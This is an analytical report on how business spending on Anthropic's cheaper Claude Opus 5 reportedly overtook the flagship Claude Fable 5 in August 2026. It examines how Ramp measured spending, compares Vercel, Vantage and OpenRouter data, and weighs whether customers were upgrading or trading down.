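# How Claude Opus 5 overtook Claude Fable 5 in business spending, August 2026

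## The August 2026 report and the two models

On 23 August 2026 the Financial Times reported that American businesses were spending more on Claude Opus 5 than on Claude Fable 5. Both are AI models from Anthropic, a US company that charges customers for the text its models process and generate. Fable 5, the flagship, went on sale on 9 June as the most capable model Anthropic had offered to the general public. Opus 5 followed on 24 July as a model for everyday work, at half the price. The spending data came from Ramp, a payments company whose cards and software tens of thousands of businesses use. The report did not give Opus 5's share of the spending, so the size of its lead is unknown.

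The cheaper model outselling the more expensive one was news because business customers had tended to move to the strongest model on sale, and AI companies had planned around that habit. Nusca (2026), in *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point?*, quotes the newspaper's view that the shift, if it lasted, "could radically alter the business model of frontier labs", the companies that build the most advanced models. Those companies had put most of their development money into training ever larger models. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public for the first time.

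### How the claim travelled

Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, writes a monthly letter on what businesses spend on AI. His August letter, *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, came out on 12 August and gave the first public figures on business use of Fable 5. Kharazian found the uptake weak for a model he called the best ever to reach the market, and concluded that businesses had reached a limit on what they would pay. He compared Fable 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model of Anthropic's rival OpenAI. The letter does not cover Opus 5, which had been on sale for only the last eight days of July.

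The comparison between the two Anthropic models appeared eleven days later, in George Hammond's August 2026 Financial Times article, *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. Ramp's letter does not include the comparison, so Hammond must have drawn on other Ramp data. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026), a same-day summary of the article, reported that the data covered 70,000 companies and that Fable 5 still accounted for no more than about 11% of their spending on Anthropic's products.

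Hammond also offered an explanation, which came from analysts and Anthropic investors rather than from the spending data. They told the newspaper that Fable 5 was expensive and that older models could handle most business work. One of them, Miles Clements, is a partner at the investment firm Accel, which has put nearly $1 billion into Anthropic. "Most people don't need to operate at the frontier," he said. Anthropic declined to comment.

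The fullest retelling of the overtaking itself is in Chinese. Zhao Ying (赵颖), in *AI商业模式遭冲击？*, an article on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, has Ramp's data showing that business spending on Opus 5 had surpassed spending on Fable 5 since the cheaper model's release in late July. That wording fits at least three different facts:

- In the most recent days or weeks, businesses were spending more on Opus 5 than on Fable 5.
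- Over the whole period from 24 July, Opus 5 had taken in more than Fable 5 had over the same period.
- Opus 5's total since July had passed Fable 5's total since June.

The first would be enough to make the sentence true, though the last would be by far the most striking. Neither the retellings nor Ramp's letters make clear which one Hammond meant.

Implicator, a news site, reported on the same day that Opus 5 had passed Fable 5 in corporate spending within a month of its launch. The dates are consistent with this, since 23 August was 30 days after the 24 July launch. Implicator took the finding from Ramp by way of the Financial Times and added the emphasis on speed, so both reports rely on the same measurement.

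Later coverage did not supply the missing information. Nusca, writing in Fortune on 25 August, reported that Fable 5's share had stalled but did not mention that Opus 5 had overtaken it. Kharazian's September letter for Ramp, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, groups Opus, Fable and Sol together as "frontier models" and gives no separate share for Opus 5.

One Ramp figure for Opus 5 circulated, but it covers July, which is too early to test the claim. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) copied out Ramp's breakdown of July spending on Anthropic by model in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, a weblog post named after Hammond's article. Fable 5 ranked third and Opus 5, which had been on sale for eight days, ranked sixth. On monthly totals, then, Opus 5 can only have overtaken Fable 5 in August. Opus 4.8, the predecessor of Opus 5, ranked first by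 a wide margin, so Opus 5 could pass Fable 5 without becoming Anthropic's best seller, and nobody reported that it had become one.

### Three senses of "passing"

In the August report, businesses in Ramp's data paid more for Opus 5 than for Fable 5. The comparison is in dollars, not test scores or tokens. Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that a model reads and produces, and Anthropic bills by the token.

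Opus 5 would pass Fable 5 in tokens if businesses put more work through it, whatever they paid. A cheaper model can normally do this more easily than it can pass in dollars. If customers use two models in the same way and one costs half as much per token, it has to process twice as many tokens to bring in the same money. So if Opus 5 led in dollars, it probably led in tokens by more than two to one. This might not hold if customers used the models very differently, because tokens that a model writes cost five times as much as tokens it reads. A business that had Fable 5 read long documents and give short answers, and had Opus 5 write long programs, would pay less per token for Fable 5, on average, than the list prices suggest. Discounts could also distort the ratio. Still, Ramp's August letter shows that Fable 5's share of the dollars spent on Anthropic models was nearly twice its share of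 the tokens, as expected for the more expensive model.

A lead in spending is poor evidence of a lead in capability, and the August report did not claim that Opus 5 was the more capable model. A company may buy the weaker of two models because it is good enough or faster, or because the stronger one comes with conditions the company cannot accept. In Anthropic's own launch results, Opus 5 scored higher than Fable 5 on some tests and slightly lower on others.

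### Anthropic's range and what it costs

Anthropic sells its models in classes that rise in capability and price. Its guide for business customers, *Claude models explained*, describes Haiku as the fastest and cheapest class, Sonnet as the class for everyday tasks, and Opus as the class for enterprise work that needs a lot of reasoning. The Mythos class is above Opus, and Anthropic sells it as two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 is available to everyone and has strict safety filters. Mythos 5 lacks some or all of those filters, and Anthropic restricts it to approved organisations, mainly ones that defend computer systems against attack.

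Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5*, from the period when both models were current, gives the list prices (the published prices before any discount) in US dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Class | Input | Output | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Haiku | $1 | $5 | Fastest |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Sonnet | $2 | $10 | Fast |
| Claude Opus 5 | Opus | $5 | $25 | Moderate |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mythos | $10 | $50 | Slower |

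Opus 5 costs the same as Opus 4.8, so businesses that upgraded from Opus 4.8 got a better model without paying more per token. Switching from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 doubled the price per token. Mythos 5 costs the same as Fable 5.

In the guide, Anthropic recommends Fable to customers whose own tests show Opus performing poorly on some tasks. If Opus already does the work well enough, its speed and price may make it the better choice. But Anthropic's general advice in the same guide is to start with the most intelligent model on general sale and adjust from there, so a business could end up with a different model depending on which advice it follows.

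"Input" in the table is everything the customer sends, including the question, any documents, and the earlier turns of a conversation. "Output" is everything the model produces, including its reasoning before it answers. Anthropic's documentation page *Pricing* estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens. It also works through the bill for an hour of coding with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. At Fable 5's list prices, the input costs 50 cents and the output 75 cents, for a total of $1.25. At Opus 5's list prices, the total is about 63 cents. Output is less than a quarter of the tokens in this example but 60% of the bill.

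Few large customers pay exactly these rates. A program that repeatedly sends the same long instructions can have Anthropic store them, and each rereading then costs a tenth of the normal input price on both models. If 40,000 of the 50,000 input tokens in the example are reread from storage, the session costs 89 cents on Fable 5 and about 45 cents on Opus 5, not counting the cost of storing the text. Anthropic takes 50% off work that can wait for an answer, and the largest customers may negotiate further discounts. The storage and waiting discounts are the same percentage for both models, so Opus 5 still costs half as much as Fable 5 when the token counts are equal.

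The two models often use different numbers of tokens for the same job, and one reason is the effort setting, which controls how much reasoning a model does on a task and so how many tokens it uses. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* lists five levels from "low" to "max", with "high" as the default on both Fable 5 and Opus 5. Each model's price per token stays the same at every level, but the number of tokens changes, so a customer who runs Opus 5 at "max" may pay more for a finished job than one who runs Fable 5 at "low".

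A safety classifier is a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Fallback means sending a blocked request to another, usually less capable, model. When Fable 5 launched, its fallback was Opus 4.8, but Anthropic later announced in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that blocked requests about biology would go to Opus 5 instead. Some of the work customers meant for Fable 5 therefore went to Opus 5 without anyone choosing the cheaper model. The amount was probably small, because Anthropic reported at Fable 5's launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

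Anthropic sells subscriptions as well as charging by the token, and it included the two models on different terms. Paid plans included Fable 5 at launch and again, up to a limit, for a week in July. After that week, subscribers had to buy extra credits to use it. Opus 5 became the default model on Max, one of the individual plans, on the day it launched, so Max subscribers used it unless they chose another model.

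### From launch to report

- **9 June 2026:** Anthropic launches Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small group of approved organisations.
- **12 June:** Anthropic withdraws both models for all customers after a US government order, as it announced that day in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).
- **1 July:** Fable 5 returns, one day after the government lifts the order.
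- **24 July:** Anthropic launches Opus 5.
- **12 August:** Ramp publishes its first figures on business use of Fable 5.
- **23 August:** The Financial Times reports that Opus 5 has passed Fable 5 in business spending, and Implicator repeats the finding.

The usual description of Fable 5 as two months old when its growth stalled is a little misleading because of the withdrawal. The August report came 75 days after the model's launch, but customers could buy it on only about 57 of those days. Companies that buy their AI through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud platforms had even less time, because Anthropic restored access on its own services first and promised it on those platforms only "as quickly as possible" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

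Fable 5 had also been on sale for less than four weeks, excluding the period when it was withdrawn, when Opus 5 arrived as a cheaper and nearly equal alternative. Large companies often take longer than that to test and approve a new model, so many that began testing Fable 5 in July would have had Opus 5 to compare it with before they finished. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 was the fourth model Anthropic had released in under two months, and that it arrived as business customers were growing more concerned about the size of their AI bills.

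## How Ramp measured the spending

Ramp publishes AI spending figures from two datasets. The finding that Opus 5 had passed Fable 5 almost certainly came from the smaller one, which is Ramp's source for spending by model. Its data comes from a tool that companies connect to their accounts with Anthropic, OpenAI and other suppliers. The larger dataset records what companies pay through Ramp's cards and invoice software, and Ramp uses it to count how many businesses pay each AI company.

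### Who pays: the AI Index

The Ramp AI Index is based on the larger dataset. In Ramp's letter *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, which launched the current version of the index in June, Kharazian put the sample at more than 70,000 US businesses. According to the index's page, Ramp's software reads the receipts and bills that customers upload and identifies AI products by the seller's name and the items listed. A business counts as an Anthropic user in any month in which it paid Anthropic anything. In July, 43.5% of the sample counted as Anthropic users and 39.7% as OpenAI users.

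A dental practice with one subscription therefore counts as much as a software company that spends a million dollars a month. The same records give Ramp each firm's total AI spending per employee. The count probably misses some AI use because employees may use free tools or personal accounts.

These businesses are a fairly broad group. Ramp says software startups make up less than 10% of its active customers, and its largest customer groups include professional services, health care, manufacturing and construction. It acknowledges that its customers grow faster than the average American business and adopt new technology more readily.

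### Which model: the token-management product

The figures for individual models come from AI Token Spend Management, a product Ramp launched in July. A company gives Ramp a key to its account with each AI supplier. Every day, Ramp's software imports data on how many tokens the company used, on which models, and at what cost.

Far fewer companies use this product than use Ramp's cards. *Ramp launches AI token spend tool for finance teams* (Bacudo, 2026) reported on 20 July that Ramp had developed it with more than 1,300 businesses, which together handled over 100 trillion tokens a month. By early December the number of businesses had grown to more than 2,900, according to the product's sales page, Ramp's *AI Spend Management*. Ramp has not published the number of businesses behind its July or August figures. Companies can sign up without a Ramp card, so some of them may not appear in the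 card data.

By a rough calculation, Ramp's model-level figures probably cover about 1% of Anthropic's sales. The average price Ramp recorded across suppliers fell from a peak of $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents by early September. At those prices, 100 trillion tokens cost between $68 million and $115 million. If about 60% of that went to Anthropic, the sample's Anthropic spending was roughly $40 million to $70 million a month. Anthropic's revenue in July was running at $65 billion a year, or $5.4 billion a month.

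The spending is large enough to be informative, but the sample may include too few companies. Kharazian (2026) estimated in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from business customers. If spending among the 1,300 companies were even roughly as concentrated, about 13 of them would account for most of it, and one of those changing its default model could visibly shift the shares. Ramp says it uses standard statistical methods to keep any single business from distorting its research, but it does not describe how it applies them to the model-level figures.

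The product also covers only some of the ways a company can buy Claude. According to Ramp's current instructions, *Set up AI Spend Management*, a company can connect Claude Enterprise (the plan for large organisations) and the API (which lets developers' own programs use the models), but not Claude Team (the plan for smaller groups) or individual accounts. Companies that buy Claude through Amazon's cloud can connect now, but Bacudo's launch report does not list Amazon among the suppliers, so the July figures may leave those purchases out.

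Some of the dollar amounts are estimates. Ramp's *Set up AI Spend Management (for standalone businesses)* calls the product's spending figures in general estimates. For some OpenAI customers who prepay, Ramp values all usage at the rate for going over the prepaid amount, so its figure may differ from what they paid. This could distort a comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI, but not one between two Anthropic models.

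In a note at the end of the August letter, Kharazian wrote that the businesses in this sample were "slightly more tech-y" than the usual index sample, and that true use of Fable 5 was therefore probably even lower than the estimate. On the index page, Ramp describes the model-level data as "not representative" of its total AI spending volume, though similar in direction. Opus 5 may also have risen faster in this sample, which leans towards technology firms, than among businesses generally, because software teams often switch to a new model within days.

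### How the two datasets became one in the press

Ramp's August letter puts Fable 5's share at 11.4%, and Kharazian notes there that the figure comes from the token-management product. Most news coverage instead attributed the model-level figures to the 70,000 businesses. Hammond attributed a share of about 11%, which matches the letter's figure, to "spending data from 70,000 companies", and PYMNTS repeated the number.

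*OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (Chang, 2026) tied Fable 5's weak showing to Ramp's card and bill-payment data. *7月美国AI消费* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, treated the comparison between Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol similarly. It described Ramp as tracking the bills of more than 70,000 customers and did not mention the second dataset. Willison attributed the index to 70,000 companies that use Ramp's credit cards. Nusca called Ramp a payment processor and gave no sample size.

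The mistake is easy to make because Ramp publishes both sets of figures as the AI Index and explains the difference in a note near the end of the letter. Readers who make it will think that the sample was perhaps fifty times larger than it was, and that churches and building firms were choosing between Opus 5 and Fable 5. The sample consisted of companies that buy enough tokens to want software for managing the bill.

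### July's figures for the two flagships

Ramp compared Fable 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol in three ways:

- Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the dollars they spent on Anthropic's models.
- Sol made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens and 23% of its dollars.
- Fable 5 brought in about 75% as much as Sol in July, counting only spending that Ramp could assign to a particular model.

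The first pair of numbers gives Fable 5's relative price. Divide its share of the dollars by its share of the tokens, do the same for everything else Anthropic sold, and compare the results:

(11.4 / 6) ÷ (88.6 / 94) ≈ 2.0

A Fable 5 token therefore cost about twice as much as Anthropic's other tokens did on average. Because Ramp rounded the 6%, the ratio could be from about 1.85 to 2.2.

A Fable 5 token cost twice the average, clearly less than list prices would suggest if customers had used all the models in the same way. Fable 5's list price is double that of Opus 4.8 and five to ten times that of the current Sonnet and Haiku models. Customers may have given Fable 5 longer documents to read, or made more use of the discount for rereading stored text. Negotiated discounts could also explain the difference, and the percentages aren't enough to tell which explanations are right.

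The same calculation for Sol gives about 0.9, so a token from OpenAI's flagship cost slightly less than OpenAI's other tokens did on average. This is odd for a flagship and suggests that the kind of work customers give a model can affect its average price per token as much as the list price does. Ramp's estimates of prepaid spending may also have affected the result.

Kharazian's letter describes Fable 5 as costing "roughly $10 per 1M tokens", twice as much as Sol. That is the list price for input, and businesses paid far less on average. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported from Ramp's data that Anthropic's effective price (what customers paid divided by the tokens they used) had fallen 22% since 1 August to 90 cents per million, which implies about $1.15 at the start of the month. Fable 5's share of the dollars was 1.9 times its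 share of the tokens, which puts its effective price at roughly $2.20, or 1.9 times $1.15.

OpenAI's effective price fell 38% over the same weeks, from about 77 cents to 48 cents. By the same method, Sol cost about 71 cents, so a Fable 5 token cost about three times as much in practice as a Sol token. If businesses spent 75% as much on Fable 5 as on Sol, they used about a quarter as many Fable 5 tokens. These estimates are approximate because they combine July's shares with prices from 1 August.

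### The breakdown by model

The only July figure for Opus 5 is in the list Willison copied from Ramp on 23 August. The last column below, which did not come from Ramp, rescales the list so that the ten models add up to 100%.

| Anthropic model | Share in Ramp's list | Share of the ten models' total |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 28.0% | 44.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 13.2% |
| Fable 5 | 8.0% | 12.7% |
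| Opus 4.6 | 6.9% | 11.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.6% | 5.7% |
| Opus 5 | 3.5% | 5.6% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.7% | 1.1% |

Ramp's percentages are probably shares of what the sample spent on tokens from all suppliers, not of Anthropic's sales alone. They add up to 63.0%, so if they covered only Anthropic's sales, more than a third of those sales would be unaccounted for, and Fable 5's share would be 8.0% instead of the 11.4% in the August letter. Ramp also publishes Anthropic's share of spending across all suppliers, which was 51.3% in one week of September and 60.5% in one week of October, so 63% for July is plausible. The August letter also supports this reading. If Fable 5 was 11.4% of Anthropic's sales, Sol was 23% of OpenAI's, and Fable 5 earned 75% as much as Sol, then Anthropic took about 60% of the two companies'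 combined sales.

Even on this reading, the list and the letter do not quite match. Fable 5 is 12.7% of the ten models' total, not 11.4%. Models missing from the list could explain the difference only if together they made up another 7 percentage points of the spending. If the list is a top ten, each missing model had less than 0.7%, so at least eleven would have to be missing, which seems unlikely.

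A second check also fails. If Fable 5 had 8.0% of all spending, the letter's ratios would give Sol about 10.7% and OpenAI as a whole about 46%. Adding Anthropic's 63% brings the total to 109%, which is too far above 100% for rounding to explain.

The two sets of figures most likely differ because they came from different versions of the data. When a company connects to the token-management product, Ramp imports its past use as well as its new use, so companies that joined after the letter came out on 12 August could have changed the July shares before Willison copied them on 23 August. The letter's phrase "over the last month" may also not mean exactly July. Either way, a difference of about one percentage point between two of these shares means little.

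The comparison between Opus 5 and Fable 5 is more reliable because both numbers come from the same list and are measured against the same total, whatever that total is. Fable 5 took in 2.3 times as much as Opus 5 in July.

### When Opus 5 moved ahead

Opus 5 was on sale for only eight days of July, so the monthly totals don't show how fast businesses were spending on each model. Ramp has not published daily shares for the two models. The estimates below are this report's own, based on simple arithmetic from the July list.

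Suppose total spending was the same every day. Opus 5 took 3.5% of the month's money in 8 of its 31 days, so on those days its average share was:

3.5% × 31 / 8 ≈ 13.6%

Fable 5 averaged 8.0% over the month. On these figures, Opus 5 took in about 1.7 times as much per day as Fable 5 and may have led from its first week on sale.

Weekends make little difference. Opus 5 was available on six of the month's 23 weekdays, and counting only weekdays gives 13.4%. Forlini reported the launch at 1 pm Eastern time on a Friday, so American businesses had the model for at most part of that day, and adjusting for this would raise the daily rate slightly. Adjusting for growth in overall AI spending would lower it. If businesses spent 20% more per day on all models in late July than their average for the month, Opus 5's share of spending on those days was about 11.3%, still above 8.0%.

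The weakest assumption is that spending on Fable 5 was even across July. Anthropic had only just brought the model back on 1 July, and customers may have returned to it gradually. To match Opus 5 over the last eight days of July, Fable 5 would have needed 3.5 of its 8.0 points, or 44% of its monthly total, to come from those days. Daily spending on it would then have been a little over twice what it was earlier in the month. If spending had climbed steadily from zero on 1 July, about 45% of the month's total would have come in the last eight days, almost exactly the share needed.

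A tie in the first week is possible but unlikely. Some companies had already used Fable 5 in June and could resume using it, so spending on it probably didn't start from zero. A cheaper alternative also came out on 24 July, which would have tended to slow Fable 5's growth in the days when it would have had to grow quickly for a tie.

Launch-week trials are harder to allow for. Companies often test a new model on old tasks, and some of the 3.5% was probably testing that stopped a week later. But many companies take weeks to switch, and their spending would have appeared only in August. Vantage's *Model index* (2026), a separate dataset covering developers' spending, suggests that the early spending lasted. In the first two weeks of August, Opus 5 had 31.6% of that spending and Fable 5 had 28.4%.

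Later corrections could also change the July list. In September, after more July transactions came in, Ramp raised its July estimate of spending per employee among the heaviest users by about 8%, from about $7,400 to about $8,000. That estimate comes from the card and invoice data, but it gives an idea of how much Ramp's first figures can change. Erasing Opus 5's lead in daily spending would take a correction that cut its July share by about 40%, from 3.5% to about 2.1%, and left Fable 5's share unchanged.

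Hammond's statement that Opus 5 "has already surpassed Fable in terms of business spending since its launch" is ambiguous. Judging by the daily rates, Opus 5 was probably ahead by the end of July on recent spending, or on spending since 24 July. Its total is less likely to have passed everything Fable 5 had earned since June. Opus 5 ended July 4.5 points behind for the month. At July's daily rates, it would have needed until about 25 August to close that gap, and a few days longer to cover what Fable 5 earned in June. Hammond's article came out on 23 August, so Opus 5's total could have passed Fable 5's by then only if its daily lead grew in August.

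Neither Ramp's letters nor Hammond's article gives the date when Opus 5 overtook Fable 5, though Ramp could presumably work it out, because its software collects token use day by day. Opus 5's August share is also missing, but if Fable 5 stayed at about 11% of Anthropic's business spending, Opus 5 must have had more than that over whatever period the comparison covers.

Ramp's data also doesn't show why a company chose one model over the other. Kharazian told Hammond that data retention rules, which require storing customers' prompts and outputs for a set time, had held Fable 5 back, while the analysts and investors in the same article put more weight on price. Ramp's software imports token counts, costs and model names, but not prompts or answers, so a company that gave up Fable 5 because of the bill looks the same in the data as one whose lawyers objected to the storage rules.

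## Other spending data, and where Opus 5's business came from

Ramp's model-level sample is small and leans towards technology firms, so a second source would help. The best public ones come from AI gateways, services that pass a developer's requests to many companies' models through one connection. Gateway operators can count exactly how many requests each model handled. Vercel, which hosts web applications, publishes a monthly index of traffic through its gateway, and its rival OpenRouter publishes rankings. Vantage, a cost-tracking company, has figures on developers' spending. These sources also help show where the money spent on Opus 5 came from, which Ramp's figures don't.

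### Fable 5 did better on Vercel

Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), the index for July, puts Fable 5 at 13.2% of gateway spending, second to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's models together accounted for 65.1% of spending and about 30% of tokens, so their average token cost 4.4 times as much as the average token from other labs, up from 3.4 times in June. Vercel attributes part of that rise to Fable 5's return on 1 July.

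The 13.2% looks close to the 11.4% that Ramp reported for the same month, but the totals are different. Ramp's figure is a share of what businesses spent on Anthropic's models, and Vercel's is a share of what customers spent on everyone's. As a share of Anthropic's gateway sales, Fable 5 had:

13.2 / 65.1 ≈ 20%

That is nearly twice its share in Ramp's sample, so the different totals hide most of the gap.

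List prices might explain some of the gap. Many teams connect their own Anthropic accounts to the gateway, so Vercel values every request at the published price instead of the actual bill. A discount of the same percentage on every model would leave the shares unchanged. List prices would explain the whole gap only if Fable 5's customers paid about half as much, relative to list price, as Anthropic's other customers did. Negotiated discounts probably don't differ by that much. The 90% discount for rereading stored text could have a larger effect, and the notes to Vercel's July index do not mention it. Databricks, a data-software company with its own gateway and index, also uses list prices but counts rereading at the discounted rate.

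Most of the gap probably comes from differences between the two companies' customers. Vercel's customers are software teams whose applications call AI models, and coding agents are the largest use by tokens. These teams can try a new model the day it appears. Ramp's sample also includes companies on Claude Enterprise, where an administrator may have to approve a model before employees can use it.

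Vercel found that nine in ten of the teams using Fable 5 in July had not used it before, but that daily volume returned almost exactly to its level before the June withdrawal. The high share of new teams is less surprising given that customers had been able to use Fable 5 for only about four days before July, so a team that first tried it in mid-July counts as new. Early interest had been strong. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that Fable 5 drew 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8 over those four days. Fable 5 cost twice as much, so if requests were the same size, customers would have spent 44 cents on it for every dollar they spent on Opus 4.8.

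### The August data

Vercel's July index gives no share for Opus 5, and coverage of the August index centred on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reported that these models processed 56% of gateway tokens in August and accounted for 14% of estimated spending. In July they had 36% of the tokens and 8.6% of the spending. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reported that the average price per token fell by 23.2%.

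Closed models' share of gateway spending fell from about 91% to 86%. A drop in Fable 5's share from 13.2% to about 12.4% in August would be in proportion to that decline, so it would not be a sign that customers were leaving for Opus 5.

Vercel lets the public download each model's daily share of requests, tokens and spending on its AI Gateway, according to its *Access and share AI Gateway leaderboard data*. The spending data would show whether Opus 5 overtook Fable 5 there and, if so, on which day. The files contain only percentages and no data on individual customers.

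Vantage has figures for both models for 1–14 August. The table shows them alongside the July figures from Vercel and from Willison's copy of Ramp's list. Each figure is a share of spending on all suppliers' models, although this is inferred for Ramp's figures.

| Dataset | Period | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp's list, from Willison | July | 8.0% | 3.5% | 28.0% |
| Vercel | July | 13.2% | Not given | Ranked first |
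| Vantage | 1–14 August | 28.4% | 31.6% | 12.4% |

Fable 5's share ranges from 8% to 28% across the samples, and two weeks of growth can't plausibly explain that difference. The samples are too different to compare shares between them, but the order of the models within each sample is still informative.

Vantage also counts the developers who spent money on each model, and these counts show how Opus 5 got ahead. Vantage's *Spend index* (2026) covers 25,944 developers, who spent an average of $150 each in the first half of August, or about $3.9 million in total. Applying the model shares to that total gives rough figures per user:

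- **Opus 5:** 10,570 developers, about $116 each.
- **Fable 5:** 3,224 developers, about $343 each.
- **Opus 4.8:** 6,809 developers, about $71 each.

Opus 5 had more than three times as many users as Fable 5, but each spent about a third as much on average. The difference in list price explains at most a factor of two, so Fable 5's users also seem to have given it more work, or work that used more tokens. Opus 5 led by only about $125,000 over the two weeks, roughly what 360 average Fable 5 users spent, so a few large teams could have put Fable 5 ahead.

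OpenRouter's rankings are less useful because they count tokens rather than spending, and cheap models dominate the service. It handles about 250 trillion tokens a month, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. Minevich (2026) reported in *The AI 'death zone' is here* that Chinese models took all five top places in July. Tunguz (2026) calculated in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* that six models accounted for about 80% of the top-ranked models' tokens in the week of 10 August. Tunguz put the average price of those six at 50 cents per million tokens, against $20 for Fable 5.

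The $20 looks like a blend of Fable 5's list prices for input and output. Ramp's data implies that businesses paid closer to $2.20, so the fortyfold gap probably overstates the difference in actual bills. Tunguz also found that 84% of OpenRouter's tokens went to models below the state of the art, but that covers November 2025 to May 2026, before Fable 5 went on sale. He notes that the rankings leave out traffic that goes straight to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The rankings are good evidence that developers send bulk work to cheap models, but they don't show which of two expensive models earned more.

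### How customers switch

Changing models takes very little technical work. A program that uses a gateway names the model in each request. TanStack's *Vercel AI Gateway*, the documentation for a programming library, gives the example "anthropic/claude-opus-5". To switch models, a developer replaces that text and keeps the rest of the connection the same, which Vercel calls a one-line change.

Checking that the new model does the job takes longer than switching to it. Databricks' process for giving new frontier models to its 12,000 employees includes experimental access, a budget for each user and an evaluation. A company that skips the check can switch in minutes, but may learn from its customers that the new model handles some task worse.

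Large users rarely rely on a single model. In April, teams that made more than 10 million requests a month regularly used an average of 35 models, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, while teams that made 1,000 to 10,000 requests averaged three. The largest teams use model routing, which means choosing a model for each task based on cost and the task's difficulty. A cheap model might sort incoming requests, a frontier model might do the difficult reasoning, and a fast one might write the summaries. An engineer can switch one kind of task to a different model by editing one routing rule, without affecting the other tasks.

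Some routers choose the model automatically, such as a feature Databricks introduced on 13 August that selects one for each coding task. Sacra says routing has become standard on developer platforms, in coding tools and in expense software, including Ramp's. A company could therefore have moved half its Fable 5 work to Opus 5 in August and still been paying for both, so a count of companies that gave up Fable 5 would not include it.

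Employees who use a chat window or coding assistant usually work with the preselected model, which their employer often chooses. Kharazian told Roytburg that companies were using defaults to steer staff away from frontier models altogether, towards mid-priced ones such as OpenAI's Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet. A lower default effort level can also reduce spending without changing the model. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reported that Uber found medium effort gave the best output for the money with advanced models.

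Anthropic sets defaults too, but making Opus 5 the default on Max probably had very little effect on the spending in Ramp's figures. Max subscribers pay a flat fee, which starts at $100 a month according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and Ramp's tool leaves out individual accounts.

Vercel measured how much its larger customers changed their mix of models from June to July. The comparison covered thousands of teams, each of which used over 10 million tokens in June and again in July. At least a tenth of the mix changed for 75% of these teams, and at least a quarter of it changed for 60%. July was unusual because Fable 5 had just come back and the Chinese company Moonshot released a popular new model, Kimi K3. A team's mix can also change because its work changes. Still, these are big changes for a single month, and Opus 5 was on sale for only about the last quarter of it.

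A quarter of the teams cut their cost per token by more than 30%, typically after paying well above the average. Another quarter paid at least 20% more per token, typically after paying less than the average. The median team's cost per token fell by 2.9%. Vercel interprets this as users with high costs per token moving down while those with low costs moved up. But normal monthly variation would produce some of the same pattern, because a team with an unusually expensive June will tend to have a more ordinary July.

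### Upgrading or trading down

Opus 5's early business could have come from customers trading down from Fable 5 to a nearly equal model at half the price, or from customers upgrading from Opus 4.8 to its successor at the same price. Trading down would mean that Anthropic's flagship was losing existing customers. Upgrading would be routine, and it could put Opus 5 ahead of Fable 5 even if Fable 5 lost no customers.

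Ramp's July figures make it unlikely that most of Opus 5's business came from customers trading down from Fable 5. Fable 5 accounted for 8.0% of the sample's spending that month. If every customer had moved all of its Fable 5 work to Opus 5 and used the same number of tokens, that work would have cost half as much, giving Opus 5 about 4% of spending. Opus 5's estimated share in its first eight days was 13.6%. Fable 5's share may have risen during July, perhaps to around 14% by the last week, but even then a complete transfer would account for only about half of Opus 5's share. The actual transfer was smaller, since Fable 5 clearly kept many of its customers.

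Opus 4.8 was large enough to supply all of it. It earned three and a half times as much as Fable 5 in July. If every dollar spent on Opus 5 came from Opus 4.8, then Opus 4.8 had about 31.5% of spending before the launch and lost 43% of that within days:

13.6 / 31.5 ≈ 43%

Upgrades of this kind are normal on Vercel's gateway. Sonnet 4.6 had most of the Sonnet family's traffic by its first full month, even though the older versions stayed available. By November, models had a half-life of six weeks in Vercel's data, according to Cawley (2026) in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*. Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* (2026) listed Opus 5.5, but not Opus 5 or Fable 5, among the ten models that the most teams used between mid-August and mid-November.

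A 43% move in eight days would be fast even by those standards, and Ramp's customers look slower to upgrade than Vercel's. In July, Ramp's customers spent four times as much on Opus 4.6 as on the newer Opus 4.7, probably because some companies set a specific version in their software and don't update it. So some of the early spending on Opus 5 likely came from elsewhere, including launch-week trials, new projects and, to some extent, Fable 5.

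The number of developers on Vantage is stronger evidence of upgrading. At least 7,300 of the 10,570 people who used Opus 5 in early August spent nothing on Fable 5 in the same two weeks, because Fable 5 had only 3,224 users. Some of them may have dropped Fable 5 in late July, but probably not all, since Fable 5 would then have lost about 70% of its users and still ranked second in spending, as it had in July. Opus 4.8 fell from first to third over the same period, while Opus 5 rose from fifth to first.

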